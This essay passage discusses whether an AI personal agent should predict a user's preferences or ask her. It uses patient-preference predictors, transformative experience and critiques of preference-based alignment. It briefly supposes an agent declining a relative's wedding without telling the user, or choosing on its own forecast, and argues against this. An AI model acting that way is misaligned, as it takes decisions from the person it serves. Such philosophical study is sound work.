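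The bioethicist Marco Annoni uses the same distinction to argue against the personalised predictor. According to Marchegiani, Annoni argues that respecting autonomy requires more than identifying the right preference, because the patient must have expressed it through an act of self-determination. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers, but think that a prediction based on someone's own words still respects it to some degree. The disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests that prediction seems futile to those who think of autonomy as sovereignty, since the patient still decides nothing, but useful to those who think of it as authenticity, meaning that treatment fits the patient's preferences.

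It is hard to tell from ordinary practice which reason leads doctors to ask. Real predictors make mistakes and asking a conscious patient is easy, so accuracy alone would usually be reason enough. It is easier to tell when a patient's choice conflicts with her values. Earp and colleagues say that their model should reflect a patient's deeper values and should not, for instance, recommend against intravenous drugs merely because her fear of needles would have made her refuse them. That seems right for an unconscious patient. But if she is awake, understands the consequences and still refuses, her doctors may try to persuade her but may not insert the needle without her consent, as long as the fear has not taken away her ability to decide. They may be quite sure that she is acting against her own values, so they cannot be respecting her refusal because it accurately reflects those values.

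I think this shows that authority is a separate reason to ask, at least about serious matters such as what happens to someone's body. It is less clear whether that reason extends to a letter. Ruth would probably be angry if her agent declined the wedding without telling her, even if it had guessed correctly, but most people would not feel wronged if an agent correctly guessed which train they wanted.

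An AI can also respect a person's authority to decide while asking fewer questions than one might expect. Earp and colleagues note that choosing in advance whether to use a predictor can itself be an act of self-determination. They also mention a proposal to have the model draft a patient's instructions while she is still well, so that she only has to edit and approve them. Ruth's agent does something similar when it shows her a draft refusal, although her approval means little if she has stopped reading the drafts.

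### Experiences that change what a person wants

Some decisions are hard to predict because they change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it and also changes her core preferences. Paul's best-known example is having a child. As Mathony and Messerli (2022) explain her argument in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, people facing a major choice usually imagine each possible future from the inside and ask how much they would value living it. On Paul's account, someone without children cannot do this properly for parenthood, and even if she could, she would be judging it by preferences she may no longer have afterwards.

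If Ruth were deciding whether to have a child, her agent's model of her would have the same problem, because all its records come from her life without a child. The agent might do better by studying people who resembled her before they became parents. But suppose it correctly predicted that she would be glad if she had the child and content if she never did. Those predictions would give the agent no basis for choosing, nor would they give Ruth one if she trusted them.

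Mathony and Messerli dispute the claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine. They compared studies in which people predicted their happiness after transformative events, such as serious illness, with studies of ordinary events, such as football games. The predictions were inaccurate in both groups, but no worse for the transformative events. This is useful evidence against the idea that people are unusually bad at predicting how happy such events will make them. It is weaker evidence against Paul's whole argument, because she thinks an experience can be worth having for what it reveals, even if it makes a person less happy. It also doesn't settle whether a person's preferences from before or after the event should count when the two conflict.

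Asking Ruth about parenthood would do little to make her agent's prediction more accurate, since she can't know the answer either. But if the agent acted on its own forecast, it would be choosing which person she becomes, and the case for leaving that choice to her doesn't depend on her being good at making it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

So far both sides have assumed that Ruth has a preference her agent can discover by predicting or asking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the ultimate target for AI. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and cannot always rank those values on a single scale. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Someone in an oppressive or addictive environment may come to want what it offers without having learned anything that makes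 the new preference better.

They accept that an AI can safely learn and pursue preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They propose that an assistant working across someone's whole life for years should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on what this involves.

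By that standard, Ruth's agent might ask about the wedding because a good assistant does not turn down a close relative without checking, however predictable the answer. It would choose the notepaper itself because a good assistant handles such details without asking. The proposal fits common sense, but two good human secretaries could easily disagree about whether to ask about the cousin's wedding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda, and do not claim to have a decisive argument. Their approach also requires a lot of consultation, since people would have to agree on the standards and revise them.

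Their criticism creates a problem even for the perfect predictor. If Ruth has never decided whether her family or her work matters more to her, her answer may depend on when and how her agent asks. The agent might correctly predict that she would choose the conference if asked tonight, the wedding if asked on Thursday after a call from her aunt, and the conference again if the question mentioned the printed programme. It would still have to decide which prediction to act on. Asking her has a similar weakness, because the agent chooses the moment and the wording. But if it tells her about the aunt's call and the programme, and gives her until Friday, she can settle the question herself.
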